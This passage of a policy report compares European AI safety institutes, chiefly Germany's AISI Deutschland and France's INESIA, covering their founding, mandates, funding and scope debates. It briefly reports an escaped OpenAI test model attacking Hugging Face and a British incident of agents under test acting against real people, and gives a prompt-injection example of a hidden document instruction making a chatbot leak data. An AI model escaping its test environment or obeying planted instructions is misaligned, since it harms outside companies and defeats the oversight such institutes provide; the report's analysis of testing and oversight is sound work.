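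Fox and Leicht wanted a narrow institute that would spot new trends early, advise the government on AI and national security, and do technical research on threats that AI makes possible. It would not study AI's broader effects on society or write new rules. Such an institute was compatible with what the government told the AfD in July, because the government had ruled out national rules for AI models but not national expertise about them. It could therefore change course in 2026 without giving up its view of who should regulate the models.

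Academics were also pressing for a German institute. Fox and Leicht mention an open letter in which well-known AI researchers called for one and criticised the lack of a coordinated German approach. Researchers from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the cybersecurity centre CISPA and the universities of Oxford and Freiburg worked out a detailed concept, according to *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, a page from CERTAIN, a research centre for trustworthy AI. Kevin Baum, one of the researchers, warned there against simply building another centre in a fragmented field. He wanted an umbrella structure that would connect the AI companies, German industry, science, standards bodies and agencies such as the BSI and the BNetzA. This was much broader than KIRA had in mind, and the disagreement over scope has continued since the institute was founded.

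The industry associations published their demands around the time of the decision. In its position paper of June 2026, Bitkom called for a world-class institute on the British model, to be built at short notice, but noted that the government was already planning to honour its Seoul promise. The KI Bundesverband, the association of German AI companies, followed on 29 June, three weeks after the decision, with an entry in parliament's lobby register. In *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), it asked for an institute to prepare the country for AI-enabled cyberattacks, and for German and European AI systems to detect, analyse and repel them. Its members might well build such systems, so the association had an interest in the request. Both documents came too late to be good evidence of what moved the government to act, but they are better evidence of what industry hoped the institute would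 become.

### Mythos and the banks

The National Security Council made its decision two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Wählisch recounts that in those months, a debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against Germany's financial system brought the idea of a German institute to a wider public. Banks were an obvious worry because they depend on large amounts of old software, and some of the security holes Mythos had found were very old.

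Without access to Mythos, the German government could not check how serious the danger was. The British institute's published report left open how the model would perform against well-defended networks, which large banks presumably have. Germany had no institute of its own to investigate.

The timing of the decision and remarks by the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, suggest that Mythos mattered a lot. On the fringes of an EU meeting in Luxembourg, he said that the new institute's experts should quickly test and assess new models "such as Claude Mythos" and advise the government and the administration on them, according to dpa-AFX. The arguments for an institute were more than a year old by then, but Mythos probably made it urgent. Mythos may also explain why the council's decision, as Pralle and colleagues read it, seems to deal mainly with the cybersecurity challenges of advanced models.

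### The decision of 8 June 2026

The government created the National Security Council in 2025 to respond faster to crises and threats of all kinds. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs it, ministers and the heads of security authorities take part, and the council can invite representatives of the federal states. On 8 June it also discussed the situation in the Middle East and ordered a review of the laws that secure vital supplies for the population and the armed forces in a crisis. The introduction to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) mistakenly assigns this review to the new institute, but it was a separate item on the council's agenda.

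The Interior Ministry and the Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation took the lead on the institute, which did not yet have a name. They planned to start with a "virtual" institution that would have no premises of its own and would use the structures and expertise of the BSI and the BNetzA. A site would follow later, but the government set no date. The institute would pool the state's capacity to analyse modern AI models and their risks, step up exchanges with its foreign counterparts, and work with international partners towards common standards.

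A BSI spokesman told dpa-AFX that the ministries wanted to move quickly because the technology was developing so fast. A virtual institute can start sooner because the two agencies already have staff, offices and budgets, which a new body would have to acquire before it could test anything. But the institute begins with the agencies' existing staff, which does not by itself provide the "top expertise from world-class experts" that Wildberger had promised.

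The industry initially welcomed the decision. Susanne Dehmel, of the industry association Bitkom's management, told the press that Germany was drawing level with countries such as Britain, the United States and France (Bitkom, 2026). On 9 June, one day after the decision, Germany had drawn level only in having also decided to set up an institute.

### The start on 31 August

In early August, before the official opening, a spokesperson for the Digital Ministry reportedly confirmed that the nucleus was already operating and would grow module by module. According to Pralle and colleagues, it was also already in contact with the British and French institutes and the EU AI Office. The two ministries formally announced the institute in a joint statement on 31 August, twelve weeks after the council's decision. They named it AISI Deutschland, in which SI stands for "Security and Safety Institute",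 and confirmed that it had started work in Berlin. dpa-AFX noted that there was no photo call or ceremony.

The statement gives the institute more tasks than the June list. The institute is to assess the opportunities and risks of AI models for Germany, strengthen the country's resilience in AI, advise the federal government, and cooperate with "European and transatlantic partners", including on common standards. Pralle and colleagues see this as a broader remit, partly because it now covers opportunities as well as risks. That change may be smaller than it seems, since dpa-AFX's report of the June decision already mentioned both.

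Under another, more important addition, the institute is to share security-relevant findings with business and civil society in a structured way, as well as with ministries. Banks and hospitals have to defend their own networks, so a warning that stays inside the government does little to help them. The institute will have to decide how much to disclose, because a company that provides confidential information about an unreleased model will not want it to circulate among thousands of firms.

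The people in charge described the institute's purpose rather differently. Wildberger said that Germany needed a capable institute to keep pace with the technology. BSI president Claudia Plattner spoke of a decisive change in the security situation and of digital sovereignty, the ability to run important technology without depending on foreign suppliers. Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt called the institute the basis for catching up internationally in artificial intelligence. His hope is hard to reconcile with the institute's list of tasks. Testing other people's models can show how far behind Germany is, but it does not produce competing models, and the British institute has succeeded by testing American models very well.

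The ministries also promised a second phase in which the institute will cover more subjects and have more capacity. Thomas Jarzombek, the Digital Ministry's parliamentary state secretary, had already spoken of a broader institution. Neither he nor the ministries fully defined the limits of the later mandate. The choice of Berlin applies only to the first phase.

### One incident, two agencies

Under Germany's division of labour, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, reportedly carried out by an escaped OpenAI test model, is a matter for both the BSI and the BNetzA. It falls to the BSI because it was an attack on a company's computers, and to the BNetzA because the developer did not intend it.

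The two agencies would also ask different questions about the incident. A security specialist wants to know which weakness the model used to get in, what it took or changed, and how other platforms can protect themselves. A safety specialist wants to know why the model went outside its test, whether its instructions or its training led it there, and whether the next version will do the same. Each needs the other's answer. If the model attacked Hugging Face because that was a convenient way to complete its task, it may respond to the closing of one security hole by finding another. If it got out only because somebody had configured the laboratory badly, investigators can learn less from the episode about the model and more about the laboratory. Both inquiries would rely largely on the same records of the test run, which OpenAI holds.

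The BSI was a natural choice to examine this incident because a company had suffered a cyberattack. But assigning cases on this basis could send most incidents of this kind to the BSI and leave the BNetzA with errors that don't harm anyone's network.

The examples of AI safety in press reports are also faults in finished products, which market surveillance authorities are used to handling. In June dpa-AFX gave the example of a system that suggests a horror film to a user who has asked for a children's film, and in August it described a car and a medical AI that overlook something. None of these resembles a frontier model that escapes from a test. The examples may come from the news agency rather than the ministries, so they do not prove that the BNetzA will ignore such models. But if it does treat safety mainly as product safety, responsibility for loss of control could fall to neither half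 of the institute, or to the BSI by default.

### What the government told parliament

Members of the Bundestag have asked the government more than once what the institute will look like in the long run. In July 2026 the government replied that it could not yet give details of the permanent legal structure, as Pralle and colleagues report. At most six or seven weeks had passed since the decision, so it was early to expect those details.

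By October the institute had opened, but the government's answer had hardly changed. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), a notice from parliament's news service dated 27 October, summarises the government's reply in printed paper 21/8727. Twenty weeks after the council's decision, the government had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, and intended to build it up step by step.

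This approach has some merit, because a government that fixes a new body's structure before it has done any work may choose badly, and the nucleus can show which skills are missing. But the uncertainty also causes problems that the first test results will not resolve. An expert with an offer from an AI company will want to know who would employ them, for how long and at what salary. A developer deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model will want to know whether its partner might later acquire other duties, a point on which Pralle and colleagues also insist.

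The same day, mobiFlip headlined its report on two government answers with €250 million for secure AI. That figure is the upper limit of a framework contract for the state to buy secure and sovereign AI platform services, not a budget for the institute. The government said it wanted to expand the institute to assess powerful AI independently, and that it was working towards common safety standards and reliable test procedures.

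In the same answers, the government says it does not currently plan a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or code. It refers instead to its continuous monitoring and to existing European rules. Yet outside proposals list a regular situational assessment for the whole government among the institute's main tasks, and the lack of one was Bitkom's chief complaint in June. AISI Deutschland could still write confidential assessments for ministers without publishing a report, but Parliament, the public and the companies that are supposed to receive the institute's findings would then learn little from them.

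### The Greens' motion

On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag first debated motion 21/8810 from the Greens, an opposition party. Its title translates as "Strengthening AI safety: effectively limiting the risks of powerful AI systems". The Deutscher Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026) sets out the motion's demands. After the debate, parliament referred the motion to its committees, with the committee for digital affairs and state modernisation in the lead.

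The Greens want the government to turn AISI Deutschland into a capable and independent testing body. They also want more staff, money and technical equipment for the BSI. In the first phase, a stronger BSI makes a stronger institute, because the BSI provides half of the nucleus. Later the two aims could conflict. The more the institute relies on the BSI's staff and equipment, the harder it becomes to call it independent, and both would be competing for the same small group of specialists.

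To prepare for attacks, the Greens want the federal government and the states to advise authorities, companies and critical infrastructure operators on new risks from AI and to provide them with recommendations and emergency plans. They also want the public to receive clear information about cyber risks and how to protect itself. Much of this resembles the task the ministries had already given the institute in August, when they promised to share its findings outside government. The Greens would also involve the states, which run many of these authorities.

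The motion calls for binding safety requirements, which go well beyond the institute's present role. They would apply to autonomous AI systems and to systems that further develop themselves or other AI. The government would have to examine how operators could interrupt such a system in an emergency and shut it down safely. Providers would have to investigate and disclose serious incidents, and liability rules would cover both companies and their executives. When the AfD asked about AI that modifies itself in July 2025, it was told that Germany planned no national rules for AI models in addition to the AI Act.

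As that reply shows, the main obstacle to this part of the motion is that the Act sets common rules for the whole Union, which leaves Germany limited room to write its own for the same models. The Greens also ask the government to seek common standards and independent oversight at European and international level. The Act does not limit the demands on the institute and the BSI in this way, and the federal government could meet them with its own money and staff. In October, it had announced no long-term plan for that funding or staffing.

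## The French institute and arrangements in other European countries

The French government launched its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, ten days before an international AI summit in Paris. Whereas Britain had built a new team inside a ministry, France linked four existing public bodies and gave them a common task. In its announcement, reproduced in Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*, the government promised to bring together the country's specialists in evaluation and security without creating a new legal structure.

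France was late to launch its institute. It had endorsed the Seoul Statement of Intent in May 2024, but two months later France, like Germany, Italy and Australia, still had no institute, according to LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025). When the international network first met in San Francisco that November, the French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, attended the welcome evening, although France still had none.

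Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, had wanted something stronger than INESIA. Its paper *Pour une autorité française de l’IA* proposed an evaluation centre for 2024 that would pool the existing bodies and prepare for an authority created by law, which would also help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. INESIA resembles the proposed centre, but France then divided enforcement of the Act among at least 16 national regulators.

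### Two steering offices and four members

Two government offices jointly steer INESIA. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) acts on behalf of the prime minister, and the Directorate-General for Enterprise (DGE) is part of the economy ministry. Germany later paired a security ministry with a digital ministry in a similar way, but it assigned security and safety to separate agencies, while INESIA's members work on shared projects.

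Each steering office already had close ties to one member. The SGDSN is the parent organisation of ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and the DGE manages the administration and finances of PEReN, a state service with expertise in digital regulation. LeMagIT therefore considered the federation logical, although it also thought the arrangement reflected the many layers of the French administration.

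ANSSI is the closest French counterpart to Germany's BSI and contributes knowledge of how attackers work and how to test whether a product can withstand them. PEReN provides technical expertise for the regulation of digital services and answers to the ministers for the economy, culture and digital affairs. It was already known for assessing AI risks before INESIA began.

Inria, the national research institute for computer science, contributes researchers who can develop new tests. The fourth member, LNE, is the national laboratory for measurement and testing. LNE (2025) reports more than 15 years of experience with AI and over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. This work is good evidence that LNE can design repeatable tests, but much of it must predate today's frontier models, so it shows little about how well the laboratory understands their dangers.

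INESIA's four members had worked together before. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview with two of its specialists, mentions agreements with the other three members that were several years old when INESIA started, and more than a year of joint work on AI evaluation. The government could set up INESIA quickly because it mostly gave existing partnerships a name and a common strategy.

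INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot hire staff, sign contracts or own computers in its own name. The British institute is not a separate legal person either, since it is part of a government department, but it has its own staff, a budget and a single chain of command. INESIA's engineers and researchers come from its members. It is not known how many of them work on its projects or how much the members spend on those projects.

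This arrangement costs little to set up and keeps specialists close to colleagues in their own field. But each member has other duties. Its director could move engineers from an INESIA project to a more urgent task, such as responding to a cyberattack on a hospital, and INESIA could not recruit replacements. A developer willing to lend INESIA an unreleased model would have to make the agreement with a member or a ministry, and would want to know which of the other bodies could see the model or the results.

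INESIA has no powers over companies, and LeMagIT expected it to give mainly advisory opinions. In that respect it fits the definition of an AI security institute, even though much of its programme serves regulators.

### The roadmap for 2026 and 2027

The members worked through 2025 without a common roadmap and adopted one about a year after the launch. It contains eleven projects, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026). Four support regulation, three build national expertise on systemic risks, and four deal with the performance and reliability of AI and with infrastructure that all the members can use.

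The first of the regulatory projects is to supply the 16 or more French regulators with evaluation tools. A regulator for banks or medical devices may know its field well but be unable to test an AI system, and it would be wasteful for each regulator to build its own laboratory. The DGE also organises quarterly meetings to update INESIA's members on changes in how the AI Act applies. The British institute does not have this task because Britain has no AI Act.

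These tools may not be much use for frontier models, which are the EU AI Office's concern. A test of whether recruitment software treats applicants fairly cannot show whether a new model could break into a power company's network. INESIA's members must do both kinds of work with the same limited group of specialists.

In another project, ANSSI and PEReN are to build an open-source reference library for assessing software that detects AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Viginum, the state service that monitors foreign digital interference, will help. They will use public content, probably from social media. Other researchers will be able to repeat the tests because the library is open. It will need regular additions, since a detector that recognises the output of last year's image generator may fail on this year's.

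### SEPIA and the security of AI products

The fourth regulatory project is SEPIA (*sécurité des produits IA*, or "security of AI products"). ANSSI has led it since 2025, with Inria and LNE as partners. It also involves the defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, and the laboratories that evaluate IT security in France, known as CESTI.

SEPIA covers the security of AI systems themselves and of cybersecurity products that use AI. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a document so that a company's chatbot reveals confidential data when it reads the file. An attacker might also try to get past an AI-based intrusion detection program by making an intrusion look like ordinary network traffic.

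The partners begin by listing known attacks, a task already under way when the roadmap appeared, and matching them with possible defences. They are to use this list to develop evaluations and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a product with its owner's consent. Outside auditors, whom LeMagIT expects ANSSI to certify, will then carry out the tests.

The state writes the method and checks the testers, who examine the products. This arrangement can cover far more products than ANSSI could examine alone. The British institute tests a few of the most capable models itself, often under time pressure, and can change its method from one model to the next. SEPIA, by contrast, needs a method stable enough for different laboratories to reach the same verdict. That is difficult when a supplier can replace the model inside a product overnight, because the earlier verdict may no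 longer apply.

La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reported on 25 August that ANSSI, facing many requests to assess products that contain AI, had invited bids for an outside review of how SEPIA planned to conduct future evaluations. A review is sensible before dozens of auditors adopt the method. The tender also suggests that the method was not final more than a year after SEPIA began.

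### Systemic risks and agents

The roadmap's work on systemic risks comes closest to what the British institute does. Its French title uses the word "objectifying", which here means finding evidence of these risks independently of the developers' own assessments. LeMagIT notes that OpenAI and Anthropic designed their own methods for judging how dangerous their models are. Outside researchers and companies, such as the French testing firm Giskard, have examined some risks, including the manipulation of information. For the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the public usually has to rely on the developers' assessments.

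The British institute's published tests are an exception to that last point, at least for cyberattacks and biology. But a French minister who reads them depends on what a foreign government chooses to test and publish.

INESIA's members intend to identify the most useful research projects, list and assess methods for reducing the risks, and assemble data for tests. Most of this is groundwork. A team can review the research on biological weapons and write good test questions without access to any unreleased model, but it needs the newest model to find out how that model answers them. The plan does not list any models to test.

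French regulators will probably have little use for these results. The results matter more for national security, which is where the government placed the analysis of systemic risks when it announced INESIA. They could also help the AI Office if INESIA passes them on.

The project on agents follows the same steps, but evaluators have to judge a whole sequence of actions and the environment in which the agent acts. A travel-booking agent may give a correct answer at every step and still spend money its user never approved. The international network's representatives see progress in evaluating language models but regard agents as a major challenge. INESIA plans to share its work on both subjects with the other institutes.

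Tests of agents also need a secure place to run. As part of its shared infrastructure, INESIA plans to design and deploy software and hardware for evaluations, along with data sets, test scripts and rankings of models and agents. The French wrote their roadmap before the British incident of July 2026, in which agents under test acted against real people online. That incident is a good reason to build live monitoring and limits on internet access into the infrastructure from the start.

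For performance and reliability, the members are to organise challenges around specific evaluation tasks, open to French and foreign participants. The details were still to come. The members will also follow new research and hold an annual scientific meeting.

LeMagIT mainly criticises the roadmap for setting no public dates for its most important products. The regulators therefore do not know when their tools will arrive, and it will be hard to tell at the end of 2027 whether INESIA is behind schedule. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister responsible for AI, nevertheless said the roadmap gave the institute a clear and ambitious course.

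### Inria's programme and the lack of published tests

Inria announced a research programme called *Évaluation de l'IA* ("AI evaluation") on 22 September 2026, as part of the state investment plan France 2030. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from a French science information service, reports that the programme has €13.5 million in funding and covers the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems.

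Inria and LNE had already agreed to set up a programme of the same name in May 2024, more than two years earlier and before INESIA existed, according to LNE's *AI* (2024). They wanted a centre for research, experiments and inspections that would develop methods and tools for applying the AI Act.

The €13.5 million goes to a programme led by one of INESIA's four members, not to INESIA itself, and it is unknown how much the other three will receive. The British institute's budget for a single year is several times the French programme's total. The money can still pay for useful research on methods, which other institutes could adopt at little cost.

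Evaluation will remain out of reach if developers refuse to share information such as a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), according to Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence*. Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, therefore wants closer relations with the developers, and believes Inria can achieve this by building its own tests that the companies find useful. When journalists asked him which criteria a good evaluation should use, however, he referred them to the International AI Safety Report.

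Sportisse's condition is stricter than some tests require. The British institute's cyber tests, for example, do not need a copy of the weights. Weights matter more for research that examines or changes a model's internals. His point about credibility is more convincing, because a company has little reason to spend time with evaluators who cannot tell it anything new.

INESIA appears to have published no evaluation of a named frontier model comparable to the British reports on Mythos Preview or GPT-6.2 Astra. It has given the international network methodological advice on choosing tests when staff and computing power are scarce. Its members may also have tested models confidentially for the government, but the public cannot judge such work.

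On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting with governments and companies to try to improve the conditions for independent testing. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, backed a common text, according to Libnanews' *Segurança internacional da IA* (2026). The text supports independent evaluations covering malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory of non-sensitive results. The French presidency's statement included no timetable or penalties. The companies' support may make it easier for INESIA to ask for a model, but the institute would still need their consent.

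### The Franco-German declaration of July 2026

France and Germany agreed to cooperate on AI safety on 17 July 2026, about six weeks before the German institute formally opened. The agreement takes up three sentences in the conclusions of the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026), a joint meeting of the two governments. The governments announce "future collaboration between their respective AI safety institutes", naming INESIA and "its German counterpart". The institutes are to share best practices and build their abilities by exchanging knowledge and expertise. The governments also promise to deepen their institutional cooperation and contribute to European efforts.

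The paragraph contains no budget, project, deadline or staff numbers. It also leaves out joint tests, access to models and the exchange of confidential results, which would matter most if a dangerous model appeared. Two young institutes can save time by comparing methods, but if neither has access to an unreleased model, neither government can learn from the exchange what that model can do.

In the same conclusions, the two governments' plans for building AI models were more specific and further along than their plans for testing them. They agreed on a roadmap for joint challenges between SPRIND, the German agency for breakthrough innovation, and a planned French counterpart. They also wanted to set up the organisations behind their European Frontier AI initiative "in the very short term" and expected a third member state to join before the end of the summer. The initiative is meant to strengthen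 Europe's own development of frontier AI through computing power, talent, research and investment.

The two governments also issued a separate declaration on AI that day. It names the SGDSN and the DGE alongside the two institutes, according to Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026). France and Germany intend to strengthen the expertise available to the EU AI Office and pursue their cooperation in the EU, NATO and the United Nations. Alliancy describes INESIA as a future institute, but it was almost 18 months old, while the German institute had not yet opened.

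Press accounts differ slightly on how far the work had advanced. Alliancy found no details of practical projects or funding in the declaration, while MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) reports the governments as saying that some projects were already under way. Both accounts can be true if the declaration mentions projects without describing them. MLex also links these projects to a shared voice in the global AI market, so they may concern industry more than testing.

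Research cooperation between the two countries has a firmer structure. On 18 June 2026, Inria and the German research centre DFKI agreed to create a joint centre that will study secure and trustworthy AI, among other subjects. They planned to set up offices in both countries from July, according to DFKI's *Milestone for Europe’s Digital Sovereignty* (2026). The centre is separate from the two institutes and is open to more universities, companies and public bodies. Inria belongs to the French institute, INESIA, and can share the centre's findings with it directly. DFKI is not part of the nucleus of AISI Deutschland, so the German institute would need its own link to the centre.

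Germany has also signed a declaration with Britain, which the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce reproduces in *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. In it, the two governments say they want states to keep an "expert, up to date understanding" of what advanced AI can do. The British institute already has much of that understanding, so Germany may gain more from this partnership in the short term. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger named the British institute as the model for the German one, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). In its first phase, however, AISI Deutschland looks more like INESIA, since it too relies on existing agencies and has no long-term budget.

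### Other European states

Outside Britain, France and Germany, no European state appears to have founded an AI security institute. Most of the others have an authority for the AI Act or are setting one up. It is unclear whether any other government has a firm plan for an institute, or whether any other parliament has debated a demand like the German Greens'.

Italy is the most conspicuous country without an institute, because it endorsed the Seoul statement with France and Germany. An Italian law of September 2025 gave the main tasks under the AI Act to the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency. Italy could therefore copy the first phase of the German institute by making its cybersecurity agency one half of a joint body. But neither agency's role under the Act amounts to testing frontier models for the government.

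Spain was early to set up supervision, creating its agency AESIA in 2023. The Netherlands has also concentrated on supervision. In 2024 its data protection authority and its inspectorate for digital infrastructure recommended that the two of them coordinate the work of the Dutch regulators.

Ireland named 15 authorities in September 2025 and planned a central AI office for August 2026. That office was to coordinate national enforcement, without the European AI Office's authority over general-purpose models. Poland's government drafted a law to create a commission on the development and security of AI, which would also be a supervisor. In Austria, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator RTR runs a service desk that advises companies and the public on the Act.

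Among the Nordic countries, Denmark made its Agency for Digital Government the coordinating authority in 2025, and Finland chose its transport and communications agency, Traficom. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, supported the Paris text of November 2026 on independent evaluations, but his support does not commit Finland to carrying them out. Norway is outside the EU but planned to adopt the Act through the European Economic Area, with its communications authority as coordinator.

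Switzerland is not bound by the Act, so it does not have to create even the kind of central supervisor that its neighbours need. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to adapt Swiss law mainly sector by sector.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, may give member states some of the knowledge they cannot gather themselves. In September 2026, after negotiations that began in June, it gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and started testing the model, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026). OpenAI had already given the agency access to its most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 to a group of mostly American organisations, so ENISA did not get pre-deployment access to it. It is not known whether ENISA will share detailed findings with national governments or test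 anything beyond cybersecurity. The answers will partly determine whether smaller states need their own institutes.

### The European bodies compared

The table includes two regulators, the EU AI Office and Spain's AESIA, for comparison. A body marked "Unknown" in the last column may still have access, because developers and governments can keep access agreements confidential.

| Body | Founded | Host | Staff | Budget | Regulatory role | Access to unreleased models |
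|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | Cabinet Office, formerly the science ministry | More than 250 | About £66 million a year; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | None | Yes, under voluntary agreements with major developers |
| INESIA (France) | 31 January 2025 | No separate host; SGDSN and DGE steer four member bodies | Drawn from the members; number unknown | Unknown; Inria's related programme has €13.5 million | No powers; supports the regulators | Unknown |
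| AISI Deutschland | Decision on 8 June 2026; formal start on 31 August 2026 | BSI and BNetzA, under the interior and digital ministries | Unknown; long-term staffing undecided | Unknown; long-term funding undecided | None, but both host agencies have powers of their own | Unknown |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Unknown | Unknown | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Unknown |
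| AESIA (Spain) | 2023 | Ministry for digital transformation | Unknown | Unknown | Supervises AI systems under the AI Act | Unknown |

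## Which risks and which models an institute should cover

Nearly everyone who has proposed a German institute wants it to test frontier models and advise the government, but they disagree about what it should test for. An institute could examine only whether a model helps people break into networks or build weapons, or it could also examine whether the model treats job applicants fairly and protects patients' privacy. Wählisch describes the first kind as a specialist laboratory and the second as a public institution that studies how AI affects people across society.

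### The narrow view

The industry association Bitkom makes a detailed case for the specialist laboratory. In its June 2026 position paper, *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, it asks for a mandate limited to research and situational assessments on what frontier models can do, what effects they have and how good their safeguards are. It names four risks in particular: offensive cyber abilities, misuse for developing weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and mass manipulation. Bitkom wants the institute to stay out of labour, consumer and data protection and AI ethics, and to leave AI competitiveness and the building of data centres to other parts of government, which could still consult the institute's experts. It calls this restraint *Missionsdisziplin*, or mission discipline.

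The four risks almost match the subjects of the British institute's first trends report. This overlap is weak evidence that the list is right, because Bitkom openly took the British institute as its model.

Bitkom's argument starts with a shortage of people. It considers the staff's technical skill decisive, and believes that a reputation for excellent research attracts both recruits and companies willing to share unreleased models. A small team will earn that reputation sooner if it works on a few risks. The British institute's experience supports this. Even with its large staff, it took five months to build Zero Energy, the cyber range that the newest models solved at the first attempt. A much smaller German team could hardly keep up in four fields, let alone ten.

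But the shortage of engineers is an argument only against tasks that need engineers. A psychologist who studies how nurses respond to an AI's advice could not have built a cyber range, so hiring one takes money and some of the management's attention but does not take an engineer away from other work. Testing recruitment software for discrimination does need engineers, so the argument fully applies there. Even then, the shortage can be a reason to pool engineers. If Germany has few people who can test a model properly, its regulators cannot each employ their own team. For the same reason, the French institute, INESIA, plans to build tools for all the French regulators.

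The case for a new body also depends on whether anyone else already deals with frontier risks to national security. Bitkom criticises the missing situational assessment but does not quite claim that nobody covers these risks, and it warns against duplicating the work of the BSI and the BNetzA. In cybersecurity, at least, such work already exists. The BSI's annual report of November 2026 covers AI-enabled attacks, and BSI president Claudia Plattner expects more of them to come from autonomous agents, according to dpa-AFX's *Alltagsgeräte im Visier* (2026). Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt said that criminals took an average of 61 days to exploit a known security hole in 2024 and only eight by mid-2026.

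The BSI also acts on new findings about AI. In early December it called for a rapid switch to quantum-safe encryption, which should withstand future quantum computers. It was responding to recent publications by AI companies and American security authorities, according to Deutschlandfunk's *BSI und US-Behörden raten wegen KI zu besserer Verschlüsselung* (2026). The agency reacted quickly, but it relied on what others had chosen to publish, and Germany had no authority that could test the models itself.

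The gap is wider for the other three risks. No German authority is known to test frontier models for help with biological weapons, for loss of control or for mass manipulation. If an institute is meant to do what nobody else does, there is a stronger case for assigning its staff to these risks than to cybersecurity.

Bitkom's remaining premise, set out in a press statement of 9 June, is that others already deal competently with labour, consumer and data protection and with AI ethics. This is its weakest premise. Germany has authorities for the first three, with powers that the institute will lack, but an authority can be responsible for a question without being able to test a model. Bitkom gives no evidence that the existing work is competent. It also has an interest in the matter, because it represents more than 2,300 companies, many of which have to obey these rules and may prefer an institute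 that does not look for related faults in their products.

Bitkom's best reply is that regulators can call on the institute's experts. It notes that other British departments regularly ask the British institute for advice, so a specialist body can evidently be useful outside its own subjects. But the institute can put off a request whenever a new frontier model arrives, and a data protection authority may have no one else to ask.

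Manipulation, which is on Bitkom's own list, is also hard to separate from the subjects Bitkom excludes. To say that a chatbot manipulates voters, an evaluator has to decide where legitimate persuasion ends. That is an ethical question, and an evaluator can't answer it by measuring how many people changed their minds.

### The wide view

The main alternative is the concept that researchers from DFKI and other centres drew up for a "German AI Safety Institute", or DAISI. CERTAIN credits it to Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski of DFKI, Johann Laux of Oxford, Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic of CISPA, and Markus Langer of Freiburg. It is probably the broader design that Pralle and colleagues attribute to a group of researchers and date to October 2025. According to Wählisch, the DFKI researchers would add ethics, privacy and human oversight to the remit, as well as the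 AI used by employers, hospitals, police forces and other public services. Their guiding principle is that the institute should enable the use of AI, not slow it down.

DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, has been less specific. He called for an institute that follows the development of AI and its risks and continuously advises the government, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*. His proposal is compatible with Bitkom's position.

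There are good reasons to prefer the wide list, because even AI that is far from the frontier can do serious harm in a job centre or a police station. If a program wrongly marks someone as a suspect or rejects their job application, that person usually cannot examine the program and may never learn that it was involved. A public body with its own engineers could examine it on behalf of everyone affected.

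Some of the subjects also overlap with Bitkom's. Human oversight, on the researchers' list, and loss of control, on Bitkom's, both depend on whether a person notices that a system is going wrong and can stop it. A police officer who accepts every suggestion from a program without checking makes the same mistake as an engineer who approves every step of an AI agent without reading it. Research on oversight in policing would therefore also help to protect against AI agents going wrong.

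However, each added field has its own laws, data and specialists. An evaluator testing whether a diagnostic system works in a German hospital needs patient records and doctors, and early access to an American model is of little use. The government has not settled the size of the institute's staff, and an institute that took on all these fields at once could easily cover most of them badly. Pralle and colleagues also warn that an unsettled remit may make developers hesitate to give it access to a model.

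Bitkom also believes that a short list of tasks helps an institute resist political capture. It probably helps somewhat, since political parties are more likely to fight over fairness at work than over how many hacking tasks a model can complete. But the American institute's job was mainly technical, and the Trump administration still changed its name and priorities in 2025.

The researchers have a good answer to the objection about capacity. Baum's umbrella structure would leave much of the work to existing authorities, laboratories and standards bodies, so the institute would need fewer specialists. It could direct a health regulator to the right experts, but it could tell ministers what a new model can do only if one of the connected bodies had tested it. INESIA, which has a similar structure, has apparently published no such test so far.

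Sorting the work by what it requires may be more practical than sorting it by subject. The institute would take on questions that need early access to a model or the rare skills of people who evaluate frontier models, and would leave other questions to the responsible authority. A complaint about one police force's software would go to a regulator, but the institute would test whether a new model can identify a person from scattered traces online, even though that is a privacy question. This rule gives Bitkom most of what it wants in the first years, but it does not exclude a risk merely because a data protection authority is legally responsible for it.

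### Where the German government stands

The government began with a fairly narrow scope. The National Security Council's decision in June was aimed at assessing how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. CADE's *Germany plans AI safety institute to assess risks of advanced models* also describes an initial focus on cybersecurity. That focus was narrower than Bitkom's list, and cybersecurity was the one risk for which Germany already had a capable agency. In July the council discussed a "strategic" approach to advanced models, but the government gave no details, as dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat berät über Ukraine und KI* (2026) reports.

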